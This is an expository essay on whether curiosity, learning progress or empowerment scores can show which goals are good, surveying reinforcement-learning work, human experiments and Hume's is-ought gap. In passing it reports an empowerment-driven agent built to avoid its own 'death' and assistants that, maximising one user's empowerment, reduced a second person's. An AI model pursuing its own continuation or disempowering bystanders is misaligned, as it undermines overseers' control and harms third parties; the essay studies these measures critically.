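# Can curiosity, empowerment or information gain show which goals are good?

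## The measures and the claim made for them

Most artificial agents receive their goals from outside. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a designer expresses the goals in a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations, and the system learns to act so as to maximize their total. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have worked on agents that can do without a designer's reward function, at least part of the time. They call these agents autotelic. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) defines autotelic agents as those that can learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals.

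An autotelic agent can think up far more goals than it has time to pursue, so it needs some standard for choosing among them. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks where objective functions come from. One family of answers relies on task-independent measures, which can be computed from an agent's beliefs, actions and observations without naming a task. For example, the agent might prefer the goal from which it would learn most, or the one that would leave it with most control over its surroundings. These measures appeal partly because nobody seems to have put their own values into them. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* contrasts behaviour based on structural features of the agent and its environment with behaviour based on "ad hoc reward functions".

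A few researchers go further and treat a high score as the reason a goal is good. Whether a high score can explain this is a philosophical question, but the answer depends on what the measures count.

### Information gain, learning progress and empowerment

Information gain comes from statistics. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed ranking experiments by how much uncertainty each should remove. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, written H:

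H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit. When there are k equally likely possibilities the formula reduces to log₂ k, so one fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a choice among eight equal possibilities carries 3. If Θ is the unknown thing and Y the observation, then

information gain = H(Θ) − H(Θ | Y),

the uncertainty about Θ before the observation minus the uncertainty that should remain, on average, after it. The words "on average" matter. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that the expected gain is never negative, though a particular result need not reduce the uncertainty, and that it is zero only when Y has no bearing on Θ. The same work notes that Lindley's original rationale did not come from decision theory; José Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes Lindley's method as one for cases where the purpose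 is simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon. So Lindley started from an experimenter who already wanted to know about Θ, and the formula leaves it to somebody else to say what Θ should be.

For a machine that is supposed to be curious, information gain has an awkward feature: noise is full of information. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent in front of a screen of white noise. Every frame surprises it in Shannon's sense, and no frame helps it to predict the next one. Schmidhuber counts this as just as boring as permanent darkness. Learning progress avoids the trap by counting improvement. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues gave the standard version in 2007, which *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) uses for choosing goals:

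learning progress = (average error earlier) − (average error now)

Learning progress is the fall in an agent's average prediction error on one activity between two short periods a fixed number of steps apart. An agent whose average error at stacking blocks has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18 scores 0.12 for stacking blocks. It scores zero on an activity it has mastered, and also on one where its predictions are poor and aren't improving. Later researchers have also applied the same subtraction to skill.

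Schmidhuber's own variant is compression progress. Let C be the number of bits a program needs in order to encode everything the agent has observed so far. The agent's reward is then

C(old program, history) − C(new program, history).

Both programs have to run on the same history, since otherwise the agent could earn reward just by moving somewhere simpler. His example of a large score is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens the record of many falling objects.

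Empowerment concerns control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, start from the observation that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account have something in common, which is that more of it means more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a homelier case. Is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. To turn this into a number, the formalism treats the agent's actions as messages and its later observations as what arrives at the far end of the line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

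empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is an action, or a sequence of n actions. S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and p(a) is a way of choosing among the actions. H(S′) is large when many different observations can follow the agent's actions, and subtracting H(S′ | A) removes the variety that its actions do not control. Suppose an agent must press one of eight buttons, and each lights one of eight lamps at random. Its empowerment is 0 bits, because its choice of button does not affect which lamp lights. If each button is instead wired to its own lamp, its empowerment is 3 bits. The formula takes the maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so an agent can have high empowerment while doing nothing.

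In a deterministic world the formula becomes a matter of counting. Each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximise. Entropy over k outcomes is greatest when all k are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions at random. Hence

empowerment = log₂ k,

where k is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about. Take a maze in which the agent may step north, south, east or west, or stay put. On open floor one move can leave it in any of five cells, which makes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At a dead end, three of the moves run into walls and only two cells remain, which makes 1 bit. "Distinguishable" means distinguishable by the agent: two outcomes that its sensors cannot tell apart count as one. The same logarithm appears in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving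 AI* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that protect people's power to reach their goals, where a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has power log₂ k. When reaching a goal changes an agent's empowerment, the difference between the value afterwards and the value before is the empowerment gain.

None of these formulas names a task, but each still depends on its designer's choices. The designer chooses the formula itself, and must also specify Θ for information gain or a horizon for empowerment. The horizon is the number n of actions to look ahead, and as Klyubin and colleagues explain, anything beyond it makes no difference to the score. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) says of curiosity-driven agents in general that "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that these methods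 fix the standards of success less rigidly in advance, but that nobody has yet built an agent whose norms arise from its own organisation. In these methods, the designer specifies a quantity where earlier designers specified a task. Whether this builds in a value depends on what one then claims for the quantity.

### An agent with time for one errand

Suppose an agent has time for a single errand and three to choose from.

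An agent can read a sealed sheet on which someone has recorded ten tosses of a fair coin. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences, so reading the sheet reduces the agent's uncertainty about it from 10 bits to 0, an information gain of 10 bits.

It can run a test that shows which of two equally likely drugs will cure a patient. The information gain is 1 bit.

The agent can instead fetch a key. It can now reach 2 distinguishable outcomes, and with the key it could reach 8. In a deterministic world, its empowerment rises from log₂ 2 = 1 bit to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, a gain of 2 bits. Assume the agent already knows where the key is and what it opens, so it learns nothing by fetching it.

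The sheet has the highest information gain, at 10 bits, followed by the test at 1 and the key at 0. But the sheet is worthless by learning progress, because the tosses contain no pattern, so reading them improves neither the agent's predictions of other tosses nor its compression of the record. The key scores highest on empowerment gain, at 2 bits. The common unit is a little misleading, because a bit of resolved uncertainty is not the same as a bit of control, and the formulas give no basis for comparing the sheet's 10 with the key's 2.

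Most people would run the test because it gets a patient the right drug, a benefit that none of these numbers measure. Decision theory has a separate quantity for this, the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do in a given decision by learning something first.

### Three claims about a high score

A researcher who recommends one of these measures for choosing goals may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one claim often does not support another.

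The descriptive claim is that agents do choose goals this way, and there is some support for it in people. Gershman cites experiments by Ten and colleagues and by Poli and colleagues in which participants preferred tasks on which their performance was improving, with similar results in four-year-olds. He also describes a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, who brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took an easy one, while those invited to play a game to get the pencil tended to jump. Gershman reads this as a preference for goals with less predictable and more informative outcomes, which is plausible, although the children may also have jumped because it is fun. For other organisms, Salge and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that evolved creatures with no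 specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and they say the work so far does not settle it.

Even if the descriptive claim were true of every animal, it would still be a claim about causes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, distinguish the proximate cause of a behaviour, such as curiosity, from its ultimate cause, which is that curiosity tended to raise fitness in the past. They add that the same mechanism can reliably produce harmful behaviour once circumstances change. Neither kind of cause shows that the behaviour is good. Appealing instead to what very intelligent agents would choose is open to an objection from Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

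The usefulness claim is that choosing goals this way works in practice. Most of the engineering literature makes this claim, and it looks fairly secure for learning progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which studies language-model agents choosing among very many goals, reports that methods based on learning progress have proved particularly robust because they avoid both goals on which progress has stalled and novelty that the agent cannot control. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, point to games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player scores nothing until it has carried out a long and specific series of moves. Random exploration almost never finds that series, and rewards for surprise or novelty help. There was less evidence for empowerment, and Aubret and colleagues knew of no successful use of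 it for exploration in complex environments.

But a measure can only be useful for some purpose. Schmidhuber argues that designers should build curiosity in because it saves computation for agents that seldom receive outside reward, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Salge and colleagues give the clearest limiting case, in which an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach because that state is not highly empowered.

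The grounding claim is that a goal is good *because* it scores high. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, come close to stating it outright. Their complaint about complex reward functions is that they "lack a normative explanation": the designer's numbers tell an agent what to pursue and leave it a mystery why that is worth pursuing. They propose to fill the hole with empowerment gain, and their own illustration happens to be a key:

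value of the key = empowerment with the key − empowerment without it,

with everything else about the situation the same. In the errand example that makes 2 bits. Utility functions, they write, "do not explain value", whereas empowerment gain over everything the agent can plan about "is a theory of value". The value in question is relative to an agent. It is what the key is worth to this agent, given its body, its knowledge and its history, and a sick patient enters the sum only so far as the patient's state is among the outcomes the agent can affect and observe. That makes the claim more modest than a theory of what is good from everyone's point of view. It is still a claim about why something has value, which neither the pencil experiment nor *Montezuma's Revenge* could establish.

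Other researchers do not go as far as that claim. Schmidhuber says in his appendix that he will assume "a priori" that compressing the history is good and should be done. Gershman calls a rule by which an agent derives its goals from its own state a subjective function, and he says that in the narrow technical sense any such rule is as "good" as any other. He prefers some of them for features that designers would like to see, such as broad coverage of possible goals and resistance to self-deception. Hume argued that descriptive premises alone do not yield a conclusion about what ought to be (the is-ought gap), so getting from "this goal scores high" to "this goal is good" requires a further premise that connects the two.

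### Worth as a means and worth for its own sake

The bridge premise needed depends on which kind of goodness is at stake. Something has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, as a bus ticket is. It has final value when it is worth having for its own sake; freedom from pain is a common example. Many things, such as health, plausibly have both.

The field's vocabulary makes this distinction easy to miss. Researchers call curiosity and empowerment forms of "intrinsic motivation", a term from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose definition Salge and colleagues quote, use it for doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence. This definition describes what moves an agent, not what the activity is worth. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom finds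 it interesting while the other wants a good grade. Only the interested student has an intrinsic motive, yet the homework might be valuable in itself for both students, or only as a means for both.

An agent can pursue as an end something its makers chose only as a means. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, which they treat as a proxy for an organism's future fitness. But a robot that maximises empowerment pursues it for no further purpose.

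If control has only instrumental value, the key is worth fetching only for what the agent will do with its six new outcomes. A key to six rooms that nobody will ever have reason to enter is then worth nothing, even though it adds the same 2 bits. If control has final value, the key is worth something even if the agent never uses it. The same distinction applies to knowledge. If knowledge has final value, knowing the order of ten coin tosses must be worth something, however slight, even if nobody will ever bet on them.

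## How the measures are used to score goals

To score goals by empowerment gain, an agent lists the goals it could pursue and predicts the situation it would be in after reaching each one. It computes its empowerment in that situation, subtracts its current empowerment, and ranks the goals by the difference. For example, suppose a robot is in a walled yard where the outcome of every action is certain. It can currently bring about 2 distinguishable outcomes, so it has 1 bit of empowerment.

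| Goal | Outcomes within reach afterwards | Empowerment afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key to the gate | 8 | 3 bits | +2 bits |
| Recharge the battery | 4 | 2 bits | +1 bit |
| Stay put | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Jump down the well | 1 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

At the bottom of the well, all the robot's actions lead to the same outcome, so its empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0, and it fetches the key instead.

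If a plan might go wrong, the agent averages over what could happen. Suppose the key hangs above the well, and the robot gets it with probability 0.3 and otherwise falls in. The expected gain from going for the key is then

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = −0.1 bits,

which is worse than staying put, and recharging becomes the best goal.

Subtracting the current value doesn't change how the goals rank, because the agent subtracts the same number from each. It only sets the zero point, so a positive score means the agent would have more control than it has now. Information gain needs no separate subtraction because its formula already includes one.

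The ranking also depends on the agent's model of the world and on the list of candidate goals. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent using empowerment to make decisions works with its own approximation of it, and errors in its model will skew the result. If the robot wrongly believes that the gate is unlocked, it will see no gain in the key. Ringstrom and Schrater generate the list of candidates from what they call an affordance function, which records which actions in which places change something else the agent tracks, such as its thirst. Each such place becomes a goal, so every lake is a separate candidate. A place where actions change only things the agent does not track, such as a neighbour's thirst, is left off the list.

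Someone must also decide whose empowerment to count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to raise a user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a second person. The second person had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. The score counted only the user's empowerment, so the assistants were not penalised for reducing the second person's.

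### Ringstrom and Schrater's theory of value

Ringstrom worked on this kind of scoring for some years before he and Schrater called it a theory of value. *Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a simulated agent with bodily needs. If the agent fails to meet them, it enters an absorbing state, a state it can never leave, which represents death in the model. A "valence function" measures how much the agent's empowerment changes after it follows a policy, and the agent picks the sequence of goals with the largest gain. Death would leave it with no control over anything, so it avoids death even though it gets no reward for staying alive. Ringstrom offers this as a proof of principle that one can build a self-preserving agent that runs without a reward signal.

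In the 2025 paper, Ringstrom and Schrater also object that reward functions lack a normative explanation, since an agent rewarded for honey cannot work out why honey matters. They anticipate the reply that replacing rewards with goals only moves the problem, because one can equally ask why a goal matters. They answer that a planning agent already has what it needs to explain this. To plan, it has to predict what it could bring about from any situation, and empowerment can be computed from those predictions.

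Much of the paper is about reducing the computation such predictions need. With five possible moves there are nearly ten million sequences of ten moves, so an agent that reasons move by move cannot look far ahead. Ringstrom and Schrater's agent reasons with options instead. An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the lake and drinking. For each option, the agent computes the probability of finishing in each place at each time, separately for successes and failures. It can then chain these forecasts while also predicting how thirsty it will be on arrival. Empowerment over sequences of options measures how much control the agent has over situations that may be hundreds of moves away.

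There are two formulas for the gain. One scores a plan:

gain from a plan = expected empowerment after the plan − empowerment now.

The other formula scores the key by comparing having it with lacking it while everything else stays the same. The two formulas can give different results. If fetching the key drains the robot's battery so much that it can reach only 4 of the 8 outcomes, the plan gains 1 bit, but the key still scores 2 bits.

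Ringstrom and Schrater demonstrate the second formula in a grid world with a locked door. They compute the agent's empowerment in every cell with and without the key, and the difference is the key's value. When they count sequences of three single moves, the key has value only near the door. When they count sequences of three options, it has value all over the grid. Without the key, the agent can perform only one task, so its empowerment over tasks is zero and the key's value equals all the empowerment the agent has with it.

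They prefer the map in which the key has value everywhere, and most people would agree that a key can be worth having even when it is across the room. But people believe this about keys before they see either map. The formula gives one number for moves and another for options, and it doesn't determine which number is the key's worth. An engineer can treat the choice between moves and options as a setting to adjust. If the number is supposed to explain value, though, that choice needs a justification, and the one offered is that options let the agent evaluate things over longer distances.

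In the paper's main worked example, a honey badger has to fetch a key guarded by a sleeping bear, collect honey and flowers, and take them to a friend across a mountain range without dying of thirst. The agent finds a plan that succeeds with probability 0.3. This shows that it can plan a long errand in a dangerous world, but the example doesn't test the theory of value, because the researchers chose the errand and the agent didn't select it to raise its empowerment. Visiting the friend might well not raise it.

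It is also not entirely clear whether the theory is meant to explain how agents come to value things or to justify what they value. Ringstrom and Schrater say that it agrees with work holding that people construct their preferences in context, which suggests the first reading. An explanation of that kind could be true even if agents often valued the wrong things. Elsewhere they write of using empowerment to "justify" goals, and they define an agent as a system that can interpret something's significance relative to its own structure and "act on it as a reason". This is the grounding claim, and their complaint about reward functions depends on it, because a psychological account of valuing would not give the normative explanation of rewards that they asked for.

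### Choosing goals by learning progress

Agents that choose goals by learning progress use a simpler procedure, and their designers usually claim less for it. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats choosing among goals as one part of a larger design, which also needs a function to measure the agent's progress towards each goal.

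The agent keeps a record of its errors on each goal and assumes that recent improvement will continue, so it doesn't need to predict the situation after the goal is reached. Suppose stacking blocks scores 0.12, as in the earlier example, while throwing them scores 0.04 and juggling them scores 0. A simple rule is to practise each activity in proportion to its score, which gives stacking three-quarters of the time and throwing a quarter. Under this rule the agent would never try juggling again, so a designer would normally add some random practice in case the agent has become ready for it.

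*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) explains why recent progress is an attractive shortcut for choosing what to learn. A student who wants to learn as much as possible in a limited time should divide that time according to how fast each subject will improve with study. The best division is very sensitive to the shape of each subject's future learning curve. The student doesn't know those curves, but can use recent progress as a substitute because it is easy to track.

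*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that the usual formula for learning progress may be suboptimal and proposes taking the absolute value of the change in error. If the robot's stacking error rises from 0.18 to 0.30, subtracting the new error from the old gives −0.12, which steers the robot away from stacking. The absolute value is 0.12, which sends it back to find out what has changed. The disagreement is about which formula makes an agent learn better, and settling it would not show that stacking blocks is a good thing to do.

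Newer work shows that an agent can choose its own activities without such a score. In *Is this machine playing?*, thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant each controlled a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned objective. A text file described the agent as curious, easily bored and keen to explore and learn. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented a form of bowling and ran experiments on the island's physics. Afterwards they generally did better than newcomers on four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. When the experimenters deleted a technique from an agent's written memory, the agent got worse at the task that required that technique. So self-chosen activity can be useful even when nobody computes learning progress. However, these assistants had learned from a great deal of human writing and may have picked up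 human ideas about what is worth doing.

### How people choose

Ten and colleagues tested whether people follow learning progress by giving 382 of them an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player guessed which of two foods a monster from one family liked, then found out whether the guess was right. In three families, the preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth they were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play on each of 250 further turns. The experimenters told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all the families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 to choose whatever they wished.

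The players who were told to learn spent 36.9% of their turns on the random family, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Those without this instruction spent 23.4% of their turns on it and favoured the easiest family, at 33.0%. An agent guided only by learning progress would soon have given up on the random family. Ten and colleagues nevertheless found that the models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress, along with a measure of competence that people used to avoid easy tasks. They interpret this as people being drawn to difficulty and using their sense of progress to avoid what they cannot learn, though the second effect would have to be fairly weak in the instructed players.

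The instructed players learned somewhat more. Their average final score, weighted for difficulty, was 0.756, compared with 0.721 for the others, a gap of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Of the 196 instructed players, 88 (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 others (28%). Players who chose an intermediate level of challenge tended to learn the most. A statistical model using level of challenge, instructions and initial performance accounted for only about 16% of the variation in final scores.

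Two further experiments had similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), adults moved freely among environments with learnable but noisy patterns. They stayed longer where they were making more learning progress, and chose where to go next partly by expected progress and partly by novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and those with a stronger interest in progress tended to learn better.

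The evidence on empowerment is harder to interpret. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues of adults playing an alchemy game. The players tended to create elements that made more reactions available, much as an empowerment maximiser would. But these elements are also useful to someone who just wants to make a lot of things, so the choices fit either motive.

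Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a survival and building game, for up to twenty minutes with no stated objective or visible score. In both age groups, players who reached more of the game's milestones also had higher empowerment. Some of this correlation probably comes from how the researchers calculated empowerment. They used the actions each player had tried, treated untried actions as giving little control, and added up the results over all situations. Players who try more things will tend to have a higher total and also reach more milestones, whether or not they care about control.

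These experiments support the descriptive claim, more firmly for learning progress than for empowerment. The link between children's interest in progress and their learning also slightly supports the usefulness claim. None of the experiments supports the grounding claim. People's choosing an activity isn't enough to make it good, since the instructed players spent many turns on the random monsters, which had no pattern to learn.

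### From engineering heuristic to theory of value

Researchers who use very similar formulas make quite different claims. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) makes some of the most modest. It adds an empowerment-inspired bonus to an ordinary external reward and tests whether the agent earns the external reward sooner. In a world of three connected rooms, the agent needed 670,000 time steps on average with the bonus and 6.7 million without it. In a world where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, the bonus made no significant difference. The key mattered because there was a rewarded tile behind the door.

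*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the score as a tool. It warns that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings. Calling the agent "stuck" assumes that it has something better to do, whatever its score. Yang and colleagues discuss empowerment as a stand-in for a user's goals when the assistant doesn't know them, so the goals still belong to the user.

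*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), by contrast, scores a household agent's behaviour by gains on seven values that the designers name openly, so anyone who disagrees can see which value to dispute. They left out power, tradition and universalism because they saw no natural place for them in the daily life of a single agent at home, and added one they call enrichment.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses stronger language, describing empowerment as a "universal utility" that gives states a value before anyone specifies a reward. It supports this with the hypothesis that maximising empowerment leads agents to "interesting" states, such as keeping a pole balanced. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) connects empowerment to survival, on the grounds that an agent with more options has more ways to keep itself intact,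 which would make control valuable as a means of staying alive. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) places an overall objective above an agent's drives and goals, but offers the hierarchy as a framework for understanding behaviour.

Ringstrom's position has grown stronger over time. After the proof of principle in 2022, he wrote only that empowerment "might be particularly powerful" for generating goals, in the abstract of his workshop paper *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*. By 2025 he and Schrater were calling empowerment gain a theory of value.

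## Why a high score does not by itself make a goal good

Written out as an argument, the grounding claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Goal g raises measure M.
2. Whatever raises M is good.
3. So g is good.

One argument about the robot in the yard is that fetching the key raises its empowerment by 2 bits, whatever raises its empowerment is good, and therefore fetching the key is good. The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Anyone can check the first premise by counting the outcomes within the robot's reach, and people with different values will get the same count. But only the second, the bridge premise, connects that count to "good". Replacing "good" with "bad" in the bridge premise and the conclusion gives an equally valid argument that fetching the key is bad. Someone who believes that power corrupts whoever holds it might prefer this version,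 and counting outcomes won't show that they are mistaken.

Line 2 is too weak to support the grounding claim. It would be true even if high scores and goodness merely went together, as a high thermometer reading goes with a fever without causing it. A high score would then be evidence that a goal is good, but something else would make it good. The grounding claim needs the premise that whatever raises M is good *because* it raises M. Choosing among goals requires another premise, because ranking the key above the battery assumes that a bigger gain is better.

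An agent that computes its own empowerment gain, as Ringstrom and Schrater propose, can work out why the key matters for its control. But it can't compute why control matters, so it can justify its goal no better than the agent rewarded for honey can.

### Hume's request for a reason

The classic source for this difficulty is David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739 and 1740. In its section "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason", Hume argues against philosophers who thought that reason alone could tell virtue from vice. At the end he remarks that every moral system he has met begins with "is" statements about God or human affairs, then moves without notice to "ought" statements. Since "ought" expresses something new, he wants the writers of these systems to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

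Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century took the passage to make a logical claim, that purely factual premises never entail an evaluative conclusion. Other interpreters think Hume was describing how people first come to tell virtue from vice, which takes feelings of approval and disapproval as well as reasoning. On that reading, people who already have moral concepts may draw moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect observers' feelings, as Hume often does himself. Under both readings, the count of outcomes cannot by itself establish that the key is good, because it supplies neither the evaluative premise that the first reading requires nor the approval of the extra control that the second requires.

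A footnote in the same section is even closer to the grounding claim. In it, Hume argues against William Wollaston, without naming him. Wollaston held that wrong actions are wrong because they in effect assert something false. For example, a thief who uses another person's goods acts as if they were his own. Hume first offers counterexamples. People with a squint often mislead others about whom they are looking at, but nobody thinks they are immoral for it. A burglar careful enough to go unnoticed misleads nobody, so on Wollaston's theory he does nothing wrong.

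Hume then gives an argument that needs no counterexamples. He will grant that all immorality comes from falsehood of this kind, "provided you can give me any plausible reason, why such a falshood is immoral." Without such a reason, the theory still doesn't explain what makes an act immoral. The same reply works against the grounding claim. Even if every good goal raised empowerment, we could still ask what is good about raising empowerment.

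Hume also objects that inanimate objects can cause false beliefs, so on Wollaston's theory they could be wicked. Empowerment invites a similar objection. A thermostat that can set a heater to two levels and tell the resulting temperatures apart has an empowerment of 1 bit. With an eight-level heater and a finer thermometer, its empowerment rises to 3 bits, the same gain that the robot gets from the key. Hardly anyone would think this change was good for the thermostat.

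Defenders of the measure can answer that a thermostat isn't an agent, and that the gain has value only for something that can act for reasons. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't come from the formula, which applies to the thermostat as readily as to the robot. Hume made the same point about the reply that inanimate objects lack liberty and choice. An action can mislead people without either, so a theory based on misleading people can't explain why liberty and choice matter. If the robot differs from the thermostat because it is an agent, then agency is part of what explains the value.

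### Prior's counterexample

The is-ought gap, taken as a thesis of logic, is often called Hume's Law. In its simplest form it is false, as the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960. His best-known example is about tea-drinking in England and whether all New Zealanders ought to be shot, but the example of the key also works.

"The key adds 2 bits" entails "either the key adds 2 bits or the robot ought to fetch it", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. If the second statement counts as normative, a factual premise has entailed a normative conclusion.

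If instead the "or" statement doesn't count as normative, we can combine it with another factual premise, that the key does *not* add 2 bits. Together they entail that the robot ought to fetch the key, which is certainly normative. So Hume's Law fails whichever way we classify the "or" statement.

A third category for mixed statements doesn't help. Humberstone points out in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) that Hume's Law is supposed to rule out deriving normative statements from any that aren't normative, and that would include mixed ones. Some logicians avoid the problem by rejecting the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", but Humberstone has a version of the argument that doesn't use this step. If the "or" statement isn't normative, then presumably its denial isn't either. The denial amounts to saying that the key doesn't add 2 bits and that it is not the case that the robot ought to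 fetch it. The second part follows from the denial, so by Hume's Law it can't be normative. By the same reasoning, neither can its own denial, which is the normative statement that the robot ought to fetch the key.

George Mavrodes raised a different problem in 1964. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the robot's inability to reach the key entails that it is not the case that the robot ought to fetch it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, adds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concludes that Hume's Law is false. Empowerment measures what an agent can do, so if "ought" implies "can", a fact of roughly the kind it measures would have a normative consequence.

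### What Russell rescued

The philosopher Gillian Russell responds by asking what reason there was to expect a barrier between "is" and "ought", and restricting Hume's law to the cases where that reason applies. She defends this restricted version in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) and in an article, *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

Her method uses models. A model here contains a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, and marks some of them as ideal. "The robot ought to fetch the key" is true in a model if the robot fetches the key in every ideal world. One can then shift the model by changing which worlds are ideal and leaving everything else as it was. A set of sentences is descriptive if no such shift can turn it from true to false. A sentence is normative if some shift can. Pigden (2025), in a review that is also called *Barriers to Entailment*, gives the theorem,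 which in words runs as follows:

Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every shift of every model in which the premises are true.

Suppose the "unless" condition fails. Then the premises are true in some model, and a shift of that model makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The inference is therefore invalid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false.

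Suppose the robot fetches the key in every ideal world of a model, so it ought to fetch it. If we shift the model so that the robot leaves the key alone in every ideal world, the key still adds 2 bits to its empowerment, because the number of outcomes within reach doesn't depend on which worlds are ideal. But the robot no longer ought to fetch the key, so the 2 bits don't entail the "ought". Adding the premise that the robot ought to do whatever raises its empowerment makes the inference valid, and the theorem no longer applies because the shift makes that premise false. Russell's logic deals with "ought", while the grounding claim is about "good", but a similar test for "good" could vary how outcomes are ranked.

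This explains the counterexamples. If the key adds 2 bits, the "or" statement is true whatever the ideals are, so the "unless" condition allows it. Prior's other inference has the "or" statement as one of its premises. In that case the key does not add 2 bits, so a shift can make the statement false, and the premises are therefore not a descriptive set. The "unless" condition also allows Mavrodes's example, because if there is no possible world in which the robot reaches the key, there is no ideal one either.

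None of this does much to support the grounding claim. Pigden argues that the moral part of the conclusion in Prior's first inference is idle, because one could replace "the robot ought to fetch it" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the inference would still be valid. Likewise, a conclusion that Russell's condition allows is true whichever worlds one chooses as ideal, so it cannot favour one set of ideals over another. Facts about ability can rule out unreachable goals, but they can't show which of the remaining goals is best.

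Hume's Law is still controversial. Russell's article lists Philippa Foot, John Searle and Alasdair MacIntyre among those who reject some form of it. Even if the law is true, it shows less than many suppose. Pigden notes that similar barriers separate claims about the past from claims about the future, and particular claims from universal ones. Nobody infers from such a barrier that claims about the future are neither true nor false, and Hume's Law gives no better reason to think this of claims about value. One might add that people have good reasons to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, though no record of past sunrises entails that it will, and a bridge premise could have good support of the same kind.

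Pigden's other observation matters more for the grounding claim. Some philosophers think that facts about the world *necessitate* facts about value, so that two worlds could not differ in what is good without differing in some other way. Pigden replies that even if this is so, the link is not a truth of logic. So someone can accept the gap and still hold that the bridge premise is true, even necessarily true.

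### Could goodness just be a high score?

One way to defend the bridge premise is to say that "good" means "raises M", as "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Anyone who understood the words would then know that the premise is true without needing evidence.

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the standard objection, the open question argument. Anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried has failed to understand the word. But a person can understand that the key raises empowerment by 2 bits and still wonder whether fetching it is good. The same is true of the other measures. For example, a person can know that reading the record of ten coin tosses yields 10 bits of information and still ask what good that does. If "good" meant "raises M", these questions would be as pointless as the one about the bachelor.

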